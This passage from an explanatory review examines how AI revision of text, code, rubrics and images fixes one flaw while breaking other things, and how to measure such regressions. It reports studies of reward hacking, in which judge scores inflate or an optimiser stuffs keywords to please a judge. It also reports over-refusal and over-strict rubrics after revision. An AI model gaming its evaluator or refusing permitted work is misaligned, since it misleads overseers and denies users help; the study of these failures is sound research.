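| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
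| Dialogue | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 | 27.6 |
| Dialogue | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 | 23.3 |

EFEC improved attribution the most in all three cases, but in two of them its combined score was lower than that of the unedited text. RARR's combined score was always higher than the unedited text's, but its score of 57 on factual answers was a lead of less than five points. Unedited text gets full marks for preservation, so a combined score is easier to interpret with the no-edit score beside it.

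Gao and colleagues acknowledge that neither EFEC nor LaMDA was designed for this task. They also edited 30 factual answers by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, and preservation was still 88%, for a combined score of 93.6%. At least for texts like these, an editor can correct the facts without losing much else.

Without the step that looks for disagreement, the system revised the text after every piece of evidence. On factual answers, character-level preservation fell from 89.6% to 82.6%, and attribution (this time measured automatically) fell from 54.9% to 50.6%. In one case the system changed the explanation of how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, although the evidence hadn't contradicted the original explanation.

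### A correct fact in a broken argument

A revision can do well on both attribution and preservation and still damage the text. One test passage claimed that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found that he has four and corrected the number. It did not change the conclusion, so the new version says he has four fingers and needs only one hand to count to five.

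The conclusion was false both before and after the edit, but the argument was logically consistent before it. The correction removed the target flaw and made the argument inconsistent, so it is a collateral regression in the strict sense. A similar error occurs in code when a programmer changes a function's signature but misses one of the calls.

An edit can match the retrieved evidence and still make a true statement false. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page about watching the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. Its step for detecting disagreement wrongly flagged a conflict between the passage and the page, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV.

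### Why counting characters is not enough

The character-level part of the preservation score weights every character equally. Take the sentence "The trial enrolled 150 patients", which has 32 characters with its full stop. Changing 150 to 950 takes one character edit, so preservation is 1 − 1/32, or 0.97. Changing the sentence to "The study recruited 150 patients" takes ten edits, which gives 0.69. The harmless rewording therefore scores much lower than the false number.

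In RARR's full score, the judges' verdict on intent should catch the false number. But human judgement is expensive, and *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) used the character-level measure alone. In the RARR results for factual answers, leaving out the verdict on intent would raise EFEC's combined score from 17.1% to 43.2%, but RARR's only from 57.0% to 58.5%. Most of EFEC's penalty came from the judges, who found that it fully preserved the intent of only 16% of the texts.

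Chen and colleagues also classified individual edits, which reveals some of the damage that doesn't show up in an average. They called an edit "bad" if it lowered attribution by more than 0.1, and "unnecessary" if it did so to a text whose attribution had been above 0.9. On 150 factual answers, their own editor, PURR, made no unnecessary edits. RARR had a respectable average but sometimes made a text less well supported. Like the measures they are based on, these categories can miss the loss of an important qualification when the revised sentence is well supported.

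More sophisticated general measures haven't solved the problem. Laban and colleagues compared several of them with their own document-specific scores on 9,851 edited documents. The hardest cases were those where the original and edited versions had similar lengths, so length alone didn't indicate damage. In these cases, GPT-5.4 as a judge agreed best with the document-specific scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean identical rankings). Character-level and word-overlap measures reached about 0.40. They tended to score harmless changes too low, while embeddings and model judges tended to score damaged documents too high.

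The document-specific scores served as the standard in that comparison, so any faults in them would also lower the correlations. Such scores suit a recipe or a set of accounts because a program can extract the ingredients or the payments. An essay has no such structure, so someone would first have to decide what counts as its content.

RARR's evaluation included a check that resembles a pass-to-pass test but works on ordinary prose. Each factual answer or reasoning passage had been written in response to a question, so a model was given only the revised text and had to answer the same question. Accuracy rose by about 5% for the factual answers but fell by up to 2.6% for the reasoning passages, depending on the editor. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the drop came from misleading evidence and from conclusions that no longer followed from the corrected facts. The check requires questions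 with known answers, and it can detect losses only in content that someone thought to ask about.

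## Fixing one quality at the expense of another

People judge most work on several qualities at once. A summary, for example, should be accurate, complete and short. If a critic complains only about its length, the reviser looks for words to cut, and every cut seems to help, including those that remove key facts, because the critique didn't mention completeness. The summary then becomes less complete as it gets shorter.

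### Trade-offs and careless losses

Some of these losses are unavoidable. If a summary has a limit of 50 words and already uses them all for important facts, adding another means dropping one. Other losses are avoidable, because a better revision would have made the same improvement without them. Suppose a summary says that a factory closed in March, when it actually closed in May. Changing one word corrects the error. Deleting the sentence also removes the error, but readers no longer learn that the factory closed. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models revise summaries, describes this kind of deletion as overcorrection.

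One revision that fixes the same flaw without the loss is enough to show that the loss was careless. A fall in one score as another rises doesn't show that the loss was unavoidable, because that would require ruling out every alternative revision.

In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), Llama 3 8B listed the weaknesses of research papers, then tried again after feedback from a model judge. Precision rose by 8.18 points but recall fell by 12.62, apparently because the model refined the weaknesses it had already listed and stopped looking for others. The drop in recall seems avoidable, since a model can refine a list without shortening it.

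RefleXGen, a self-revision method that aims to make generated code more secure, lowered one model's pass rate from 86.7% to 69.8%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code. The review found few studies that measure any quality besides the one they target, so similar losses could easily go unnoticed.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reports an early measurement of such a loss. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticised its own reply using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, then rewrote the reply, and repeated this up to four times. Each version was scored by three preference models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer. One was trained on judgements of harmlessness, one on judgements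 of helpfulness, and one on both.

The harmlessness score and the combined score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Anyone who saw only the combined score would have missed the decline.

On these prompts, though, much of the decline was intended. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The first reply recommends an app, and the revision explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. No reply could fully satisfy that request and also be harmless. Refusing without explaining why would be a careless loss, but Bai and colleagues report that the revised replies were rarely evasive in this way. Because they scored the revisions only on provocative prompts, the result doesn't show how the same process would affect answers to ordinary questions.

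In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) repeated the training method with Llama 3 8B. The trained model complied with 42% of harmful requests, down from 71%, but its average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by 9.8%. Most of the fall came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. The first-turn score dropped from 6.84 to 6.63.

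The paper attributes the fall to refusals of toxic questions, but it also describes a second cause, which had more to do with carelessness and didn't make replies any safer. Many of the revisions used for training contained strings of repeated emojis, and the trained model learned to end its replies by saying goodbye over and over. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall the repeated goodbyes caused, and it measured the trained model instead of individual revisions.

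*Self-Refine* (2023) reports a similar problem with acronyms. A good acronym should be easy to say, easy to spell and clearly related to the full name, but a revision often improved one of these qualities while making another worse. The paper's remedy was to have the model score each quality separately and to use the scores to choose among the versions, instead of automatically taking the last one.

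### Summaries scored on three qualities

Yun and colleagues tested what happens when feedback covers one quality or several. They scored summaries on:

- faithfulness, or whether each sentence agrees with the source document;
- completeness, or how many of the document's key facts appear;
- conciseness, or how many of the sentences contain key facts without unnecessary detail.

An automatic evaluator marked the faulty sentences and listed the missing facts, Llama 3.1 8B revised the summary, and GPT-4o scored the result. ReFeed, the paper's own system, is a version of the same Llama model trained to check the feedback and weigh the qualities against each other before revising.

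| Feedback given to the reviser | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| All three in turn, new session each time | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| All three in turn, same conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
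| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| All three at once, ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

Yun and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that concentrating on one quality harms the others. Feedback on conciseness lowered completeness by 2.2 points. Completeness also fell by half a point after feedback on faithfulness, but that could be due to chance. Feedback on completeness alone raised all three scores, and their average was higher than when the same untrained model received feedback on everything.

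Completeness had the most room to improve, since it started at 46.4. The definition of conciseness probably helped too. It counts sentences that contain key facts, not words, so adding a key fact can raise both scores. Whether improving one quality lowers another depends partly on how the researchers measure them.

*Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) found a similar spillover when models translated mathematics into a formal language that computers can check. Feedback on the formal quality of a translation could improve its mathematical consistency more than feedback on consistency did. But formal validity fell in every setting, even when the model also received details of the errors.

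The order of the feedback matters too. With better feedback than in the table and a new session for each quality, completeness reached 63.2 when the reviser addressed it last, but only 55.3 when the reviser addressed conciseness last. The reviser may have cut facts it had added a step earlier, because it no longer had the feedback that prompted them. Keeping all the steps in one conversation narrowed the gap between the best and worst orders from 7.9 to 4.8 points, and giving all the feedback at once narrowed it to 1.5. For ReFeed, whose training examples presented the qualities in random order, the gap was 0.5.

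ReFeed also provides some evidence that losses in other systems were avoidable. Two earlier methods that target only faithfulness, DCR and ACUEval, raised it by 3.2 and 2.8 points but lowered completeness by 3.6 and 2.6. With the same underlying model, ReFeed raised faithfulness by 4.7 points and completeness by 13.6. ReFeed had both extra training and feedback on completeness, so the comparison doesn't show which prevented the loss.

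### Repaired exam questions with new faults

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used a 19-rule checklist for multiple-choice questions from education research. The rules require, among other things, clear wording, plausible wrong answers and exactly one right answer. They asked three models to correct questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and told the models which faults a model judge had found.

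| Model | Two or more faults before | Two or more faults after | No faults after | At least one new fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The models reduced the number of badly flawed questions, but more than half of their revisions broke a rule that the original had followed. Most of these new violations look careless, because it is possible to follow all the rules at once, as each model did in some questions.

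Some of the new faults may be errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged each rule 5% of the time, independently of the others, a question with 15 rules unflagged before revision would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Balepur and colleagues don't report how often the judge would flag new faults when rechecking an unchanged question.

They also found new faults in revised benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, added wrong answers written by language models. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as intended, but the share of questions with a correct answer marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. For one question about how much an atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong answer. Such an option lowers accuracy without making the question harder, so a score that rewards lower accuracy would count the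 fault as an improvement.

### Grading rubrics that became too strict

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had models revise the rubrics that a model judge used to grade reports. Each rubric was a list of yes/no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. The reports described security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud computing systems. Of the 108 reports, 36 were correct, and 12 of the flawed ones left out a real weakness that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated.

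Claude Opus 5.5 revised the rubrics over four rounds, with instructions to look for ambiguities, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. It started either from a hand-written rubric or from one that a model had already corrected using 36 reports labelled pass or fail.

| Rubric | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
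| Hand-written, after revision | 5.6% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Corrected from labels | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected from labels, after revision | 80.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |

The revised rubric caught 11 of the 12 omissions that the hand-written original had missed, but it also failed 33 more correct reports. Many of the new checks required content that wasn't part of the task, especially advice on how to fix each weakness. The share of correct reports that still passed varied by reviser. It was 11.1% in a second run with Opus and 63.9% with Claude Sonnet.

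A rubric can catch the omissions without most of this loss. The rubric corrected from labels caught all 12 and still passed 83.3% of correct reports, or 75% on the eight systems whose reports weren't used to correct it. But its reviser had seen labelled examples, whereas Opus had only its own idea of a good report. A loss can therefore be avoidable in principle even when the reviser lacks the information to avoid it.

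When Opus revised the corrected rubric, it did the opposite kind of damage by deleting the check for whether a report mentioned every other real weakness, which Opus called vague. The rubric then again missed most of the omissions. Restricting Opus to deleting or merging checks prevented the damage on both rubrics.

Asgari and colleagues also found that revision made rubrics too strict on two sets of human-labelled texts. On one set, the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 71.4% to 48.2% after two rounds of revision. All the revisers and judges were Claude models, so the effect might differ with other model families.

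### Twelve rounds of the same request

Repeatedly asking for one quality can make the imbalance worse. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise ideas, programs and mathematical solutions over 12 turns. They gave each model the same vague request each turn in some runs, such as "improve it", and a specific request in others.

Asking for more novel ideas raised originality in the early turns, but the ideas became less feasible as the requests continued. Asking for faster code made Claude Sonnet 4's programs harder to read and lowered their score for pragmatism (whether a solution is as simple as the problem allows) from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10. These results are hard to reconcile with the introduction's claim that specific requests work "without large side effects".

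Vague requests, which didn't specify a quality to improve, were no safer. Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length, and almost none still worked. The set-up probably contributed, because after the first turn the models saw only their previous output and the request. Without the original task, they could easily drop a requirement they didn't know existed.

### Rating each quality before and after

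Multi-attribute rating scores each quality separately before and after the revision. Raters can be people or models, but they need the same definitions for both versions and ideally shouldn't be told which is newer. The result is a list of changes, such as "readability up three, completeness down one".

Someone still has to decide whether to accept the revision. Suppose a critic says a safety leaflet is hard to read, and three revisers each produce a new version. The scores are out of 10.

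| Version | Accuracy | Completeness | Readability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Revision A | 9 | 4 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Revision B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Revision C | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 |

Revision A has the highest average score and reads very well, but its completeness score has halved. If every quality must score at least 6, only revision B is acceptable. If no quality's score may fall, only revision C is acceptable, and it barely addresses the complaint.

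In an average, a large gain can offset a large loss. DCR's average across the three summary qualities was 66.9 both before and after revision because the gains and losses cancelled out. With unequal weights, the average can rise even after a disastrous revision. On a test set where 90% of reports are flawed, the hand-written security rubric would give the right verdict 84.7% of the time before Opus revised it and 89.3% afterwards, even though the revised rubric fails nearly every correct report.

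A minimum score prevents a collapse but permits any loss above the threshold. The leaflet's accuracy could fall from 9 to 6, which may be unacceptable if it lost those points for a wrong dose. The threshold therefore has to suit the quality, and a draft that already exceeds it needs some other protection against losing the excess.

The rule that no score may fall protects what the draft already did well, but it also blocks trade-offs the author would gladly accept. It is also sensitive to noise, because each added quality is another chance for a score to drop by accident. Asgari and colleagues describe the same effect in rubrics, where ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct work would together pass only about 60% of it. For one overly strict rubric, allowing a single failed check raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

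To select training examples for ReFeed, Yun and colleagues combined these rules, requiring perfect faithfulness, at least 0.5 out of 1 for completeness and conciseness, and an improvement in all three. Taken literally, this excludes any summary that was already perfectly faithful, since its faithfulness score couldn't rise. A rule requiring only that no score fall would keep such summaries.

### What separate ratings can miss

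Raters often let one quality influence how they judge another, which psychologists call the halo effect. A fluent revision may seem more accurate than a clumsy draft that makes the same claims. If two scores rise together, it can be hard to tell whether both qualities improved or the rater was impressed by one of them. Rating each quality in a separate session reduces this effect, and Balepur and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of their 19 rules.

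Model judges also disagree with human judges. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 models with human labels of writing faults in benchmark questions. The best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On exams written for students, the highest kappa was only 0.33. With judges this unreliable, a one-point drop in score is weak evidence that anything got worse.

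More specific questions can make judges more consistent. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a general rating from 1 to 5 and passed only reports with a 5, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Claude Opus passed 79.2%. With specific yes/no checks, the judges' answers agreed at least 97% of the time. But a check can be inappropriate even when judges agree on the answer, and all three agreed in failing correct reports that lacked advice nobody had requested.

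The list of qualities may also leave out the one that got worse. Scores for harmlessness and helpfulness might both miss the cause of a model's repeated goodbyes, and the hand-written security rubric caught none of the 12 omissions that its author hadn't foreseen. An open question can partly solve this problem. The corrected rubric caught all 12 because it included an open question about any other real weakness in the system. For a revised text, a similar question would be what, if anything, was better in the draft.

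## Scores that miss regressions and scores that count them

Suppose two critics, A and B, review the same 100 programs, and the same reviser acts on both critics' reviews. Each program has one known flaw, a new test that detects it, and older tests that the program already passes. With A's critiques, the reviser fixes the flaw in 80 programs, but 24 of those now fail an older test. With B's critiques, it fixes 65, and 3 of those now fail an older test. For simplicity, assume that the revisions that didn't fix the flaw broke nothing.

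A score that checks only the target flaw gives A 80 and B 65. If a program must also still pass its older, pass-to-pass tests, A gets 56 and B gets 62. Someone who saw only the first score would choose A and end up with 24 newly broken programs instead of 3.

### Repairs and breakages that cancel out

Even when the whole output is checked, a score that only compares accuracy before and after a revision can miss regressions. In *RagHarnessDebugger*, Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) studied a system that reads non-disclosure agreements. A language model uses retrieved passages to decide whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The system then checks the answer, sometimes rereads the passages or fetches more, and decides whether to replace the answer.

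In the first version, this repair step barely changed accuracy, which was 80.25% before it and 80.12% after it, but the records show a larger effect than those figures suggest (see the table). The researchers used the development contracts to redesign the system and the replication contracts to check the result. The paper gives the percentages, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Contracts | Version | Accuracy before repair step | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers broken |
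|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | First | 80.25% | 80.12% | 33 (20.9%) | 34 (5.3%) |
| Development | Redesigned | 80.25% | 81.38% | 15 (9.5%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Replication | First | 79.81% | 79.68% | 25 (16.6%) | 26 (4.4%) |
| Replication | Redesigned | 79.81% | 80.75% | 14 (9.3%) | 7 (1.2%) |

The redesign made the system more reluctant to start a repair. On the development contracts, it broke 28 fewer correct answers but also repaired 18 fewer wrong ones. Accuracy was about one point higher than in the first version on both sets of contracts, but both 95% intervals for that gain include zero, so the redesign might have achieved nothing if judged by accuracy alone. The separate counts show a real change in behaviour, which a lawyer may value because the system now overturns far fewer correct readings.

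Part of the caution comes from a veto, which restores the first answer if an independent reading conflicts with its replacement. The system had stored every step, so the researchers could replay the runs without the veto and without calling a model again. Without the veto, the redesigned system would have repaired 40 wrong answers on the development contracts and broken 46 correct ones.

Repairs can increase without breakages increasing too. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a model revised its answers to 25,870 questions after reading retrieved passages. A better way of choosing the passages raised repairs from 9.32% to 13.42% of drafts, while the share broken stayed at about 3%.

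*Return or Revise?* reports its percentages as shares of all drafts, whereas Dechtiar and colleagues report breakages as a share of the answers that were initially correct. Only 47.38% of the drafts in *Return or Revise?* were initially correct, so breaking 3.05% of all drafts means breaking 6.4% of the correct ones. That is higher than the 5.3% for the first contract system, though the published figures seem to show the opposite.

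Average ratings can hide losses too. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had a model revise machine-written financial briefs using critiques from finance professionals. Another 100 professionals rated the versions without knowing which was which, and the average rose from 6.87 to 7.33 out of 10. Yet on 18 of the 50 questions, the original brief had a higher average than either of its two revised versions. Originals rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average when revised. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because a revision that is just as good will tend to score lower than an original that happened to get generous ratings.

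### A judge that clears its own complaint

The critic that found a flaw often also decides whether the revision removed it. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system for making short video ads from product pages. A model judge compares the narration with the product listing and quotes any claim that the listing doesn't support. A second model rewrites only the quoted lines. In one script, it replaced a claim about a full year of battery life with the listing's "up to 12 months".

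In a test on 410 ads, the judge flagged 134 scripts. It then read the rewritten scripts and cleared 129 of them (96%). Two annotators read the 129 cleared scripts without seeing the judge's output and found 78% of them clean. An adjudicator settled the remaining cases, and 7 scripts (5%) had a defect the judge had missed.

Among the scripts the judge cleared, its error rate is about 5% by the final verdict and up to 22% by the annotators' first verdict. The researchers included no untouched scripts, so it isn't clear how often the annotators would object to an ordinary script. The count also doesn't separate defects that survived the rewrite from those the rewrite introduced.

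Human checkers need to work without the judge's findings, because those findings change what people report. Reviewers who could see the judge's findings for 60 of the ads marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who watched the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of these two reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. The study can't show whether the findings helped people notice real defects or persuaded them to accept false ones.

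### Ratings that rise while the work doesn't improve

When a model judge scores every round of revision, its ratings can diverge from human ratings. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay and wrote feedback, and another copy revised it. Three people graded each version with the same rubric, and nobody read two versions of the same essay.

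The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 graded one version at a time, with no record of the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also shrank until it was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the reviser saw different amounts of the history. So the inflation seems to come mainly from the judge sharing the reviser's history, rather than from using a model as a judge.

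Human and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one round or later fell. With GPT-4, the gap between human and model scores was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and we can't tell from average scores whether the later revisions changed little or made improvements that were offset by losses elsewhere.

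Similar inflation has since appeared in other settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another model's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The paper reports that the judge favoured certain keywords, and that the optimiser made the model open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The scores rose but the explanations were no better. The judge's verdicts had matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

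Using a different judge may not help. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models optimised against a judge that had no reference answer produced wrong answers that both that judge and judges from other model families accepted. Requiring the judge to work out its own answer before using the candidate's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. That remedy suits questions with one right answer, which essays don't have.

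### Scoring both versions with the same checks

A regression-aware score needs a record of what was right before the revision. For code or text, the procedure is:

1. Before anyone revises the draft, choose checks for the target flaw and for what the draft already does well.
2. Apply every check to the draft and record each result.
3. Apply the same checks to the revision under the same conditions.
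4. Report repairs and regressions separately, with the number of items that could have changed in each direction.

The first step prevents evaluators from dropping a check after they see that the revision fails it. The third is harder than it sounds, as *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) shows with computer-generated images. In its experiments, a critic compares an image with its prompt and writes an instruction for an image editor. A detector then checks the objects and their number, colours and positions. One generator produces images 1,024 pixels square, but the editor returns them at 512. Simply shrinking the unedited images raised the generator's score from 71.0% to 72.0%, so the researchers shrank all the originals before the comparison to avoid crediting the editor for the smaller size.

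When a model judges which of two versions is better, the order in which it sees them can affect its choice. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, guarded against this when rechecking changes that models had made to their own instructions. The judge compared an answer generated with the old instructions and one generated with the new, without being told which was which, in both orders. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

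The main experiment in *LEDGE* used 2,212 images from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The detector had passed 888 of them and failed 1,324. Every critic saw the same images, and the same editor carried out every instruction.

| Source of the editing instructions | Failed images repaired | Correct images broken | Images correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 888 (40.1%) |
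| One general instruction for all images | 246 | 63 | 1,071 (48.4%) |
| Untrained critic | 226 | 23 | 1,091 (49.3%) |
| Critic trained on the detector's labels | 420 | 18 | 1,290 (58.3%) |
| Detector's own list of errors | 512 | 0 | 1,400 (63.3%) |

The last row shows zero because the detector lists errors only for images that fail, so the editor never touched a correct image. But of the 812 images that still failed after this editing, 9.5% (about 77) had lost something that the original got right. These are collateral regressions in the strict sense, and a single verdict on the whole image misses them.

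### Testing the difference on items that changed

In the example of the two critics, B leads by 62 programs to 56. The exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain this lead. It uses only the programs where one critic succeeded and the other failed, because the rest don't favour either critic. If the critics were equally good, each of the programs used would be as likely to favour A as B.

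Suppose only ten programs have different results and eight of them favour B. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/2¹⁰ = 112/1,024 ≈ 0.11

The 1, 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways that none, one or two of the ten could favour A. Doubling the sum includes equally uneven splits in A's favour. An 8–2 split is therefore weak evidence, while a split at least as uneven as 9–1 would have a probability of 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

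Suppose both critics succeeded on 45 of the 100 programs and both failed on 27. A alone succeeded on 11, for a total of 56, and B alone on 17, for a total of 62. An 11–17 split gives p = 0.34, so B's lead could easily be luck. But the totals would be the same if B succeeded wherever A did and on six more programs. That 0–6 split gives p = 0.03. Readers can't tell these cases apart if evaluators publish only the totals.

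The evidence that A's critiques lead to more breakage is much stronger. Even if no program broke under both critics, a 24–3 split would give p below 0.0001, and any overlap would lower p further. The data can therefore show that B is safer, but not that it is better overall.

Agarwal and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The untrained critic led to a correct image in 197 cases where the general instruction did not, and the instruction did so in 177 cases where the critic did not (p = 0.33). Yet the instruction broke 63 correct images and the critic only 23, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance if the images were independent. The images aren't quite independent because the generator drew four for each prompt, so the test understates the uncertainty. Dechtiar and colleagues, who had several questions about each contract, dealt with this problem by resampling whole contracts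 when they calculated their intervals.

A small p-value also can't correct a biased detector. The trained critic beat the untrained one by 273 images to 74, but the detector that scored it had also supplied its training labels. One person who didn't know which critic was responsible checked 40 repairs from each, and confirmed 80% of the untrained critic's and 60% of the trained critic's. Adjusting for this shrinks the trained critic's lead from 9.0 percentage points to 3.4. The samples are small, and the person checked only repairs, so errors in the regression counts remain. Detectors from another benchmark also ranked the trained critic first, so some of the lead is probably real.

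### How much each breakage should count

Requiring every older test to pass treats all broken programs alike, however many older tests each one fails. Suppose each program that broke after A's critique fails one older test, and each one that broke after B's fails 50. If we count failed tests instead of broken programs, A has 24 failures and B has 150, so A is ahead again.

Neither count measures harm directly. A misspelled function name might cause all 50 failures and take a minute to correct, while a single failure could be the only sign that the program now deletes customer records.

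Severity weights make the judgement explicit. If a breakage costs *w* times as much as a fix is worth, the scores are

A: 80 − 24*w*

B: 65 − 3*w*

A and B are equal when *w* = 15/21 (about 0.71). B wins above that value and A wins below it. Requiring both sets of tests to pass is the same as setting *w* to 1. The weights can also differ from case to case. If each of A's breakages has a weight of 1, B stays ahead as long as the average weight of its own is less than 3.

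Evaluators should set the weights before they see the results, because they could otherwise choose a weight that produces whichever ranking they prefer. If they also publish the raw counts, readers with different priorities can recalculate the score.

### Failures that aren't damage

Some older tests fail because the critique rightly called for different behaviour. If that explains 7 of A's 24 apparent breakages (about a quarter) and none of B's, A's total rises from 56 to 63, which puts it ahead of B.

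The safest approach is to read each critique before the revision and list the tests a correct fix would have to break. If a failure is later disputed, someone who doesn't know which critic was involved should decide whether the change was intended. Text needs the same care. The attribution-preservation score, for example, lowers the preservation mark whenever a sound correction needs a lot of new wording.

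Other tests are unstable, sometimes passing and sometimes failing on the same program. Suppose each of the 100 programs has one older test that fails at random 10% of the time. The suite includes only tests that passed on the draft, so a second run would show about ten new failures even if nobody had changed a line. An unstable new test can also pass by chance, making a flaw seem to disappear.

Running the tests several times on the draft exposes most of those that fail intermittently. When a test fails only on the revision, evaluators should rerun it on both versions and compare how often it fails. They should not discard every test that sometimes fails, because a revision can introduce a fault that appears only occasionally, such as one that depends on timing. Similarly, having a model judge rate an unchanged draft twice shows how many apparent regressions come from inconsistency in the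 judge's ratings.

### The cost of the extra checks

Breakages are often rare, so measuring them takes many items. If a reviser breaks none of 100 correct programs, its true breakage rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 programs with no breakages.

The cost of human review also adds up. In the product-video study, reviewing one 15-second ad took a median of 4.1 minutes with the judge's findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without, or about $1.40 and $1.00 at $20 an hour. To limit the cost, people can review only the items whose automatic verdict changed, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because the automatic checks may have missed damage in items whose verdict stayed the same.

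### Revising without a critique

Even a full count of repairs and regressions doesn't show which of them the critique caused, because a reviser asked only to improve a program may also fix some flaws and break some working code. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly revised its own answer with no judge to reject bad versions. The answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

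In a control, the same reviser gets the same drafts with a general instruction instead of a critique. The first row of this table shows a hypothetical result for that control.

| Revision guided by | Programs fixed | Of those, older test broken | Fixed with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Critic A | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Critic B | 65 | 3 | 62 |

Compared with the control, A's critiques lead to 40 more fixes and 18 more breakages, while B's lead to 25 more fixes and 3 fewer breakages. Without the control, B's three breakages would look like harm done by its critiques, even though the reviser breaks more programs when it doesn't have those critiques.

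The general instruction in *LEDGE* is a control of this kind, and it repaired more images than the untrained critic did. The critic's advantage was that it requested edits to only 65 of the 888 correct images, though 23 of those edits (35%) broke the image. With the general instruction, the editor processed all 888 and broke 7%, perhaps because the instruction also said to leave a correct image unchanged. To find out whether the critic's wording helped, the researchers would need to apply the general instruction only to the images the critic selected for editing.

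Some fixes that appear to work do little better than a control. When the speech judge in the product-video study flagged a mispronounced word, one remedy was to respell the word phonetically and record the line again. The judge then cleared 27% of the flagged lines, but it also cleared 25% when they were recorded again without respelling. In a separate blind test, only 28 of that judge's 90 flags were right, so many of the flagged lines may have needed no correction.

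Ling and colleagues came close to a controlled test by comparing versions of their reviser. One received the professionals' written comments, and another received only their preferred brief and the alternatives they had rejected. The revised briefs scored 7.33 and 7.29 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because these choices also reflected expert judgement, the comparison measures only what the written comments added to it.

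Comparing a revision with a fresh attempt also shows whether the draft was worth revising. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained one model to choose between the draft and its revision, and another to choose between the draft and a new answer written from the retrieved passages alone. The second model's choices were more accurate, by about two points with Llama and four with OLMo, and adding the revision as a third option gave no significant gain. For images, the result depended on the task. In a sample of 600 images, redrawing repaired 16% of failures, while editing from the detector's list of errors repaired 37%. On prompts that asked for a particular number of objects, though, redrawing repaired 15 of 58 failures and editing 13.

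## Accepting, rejecting and training revisions so that less breaks

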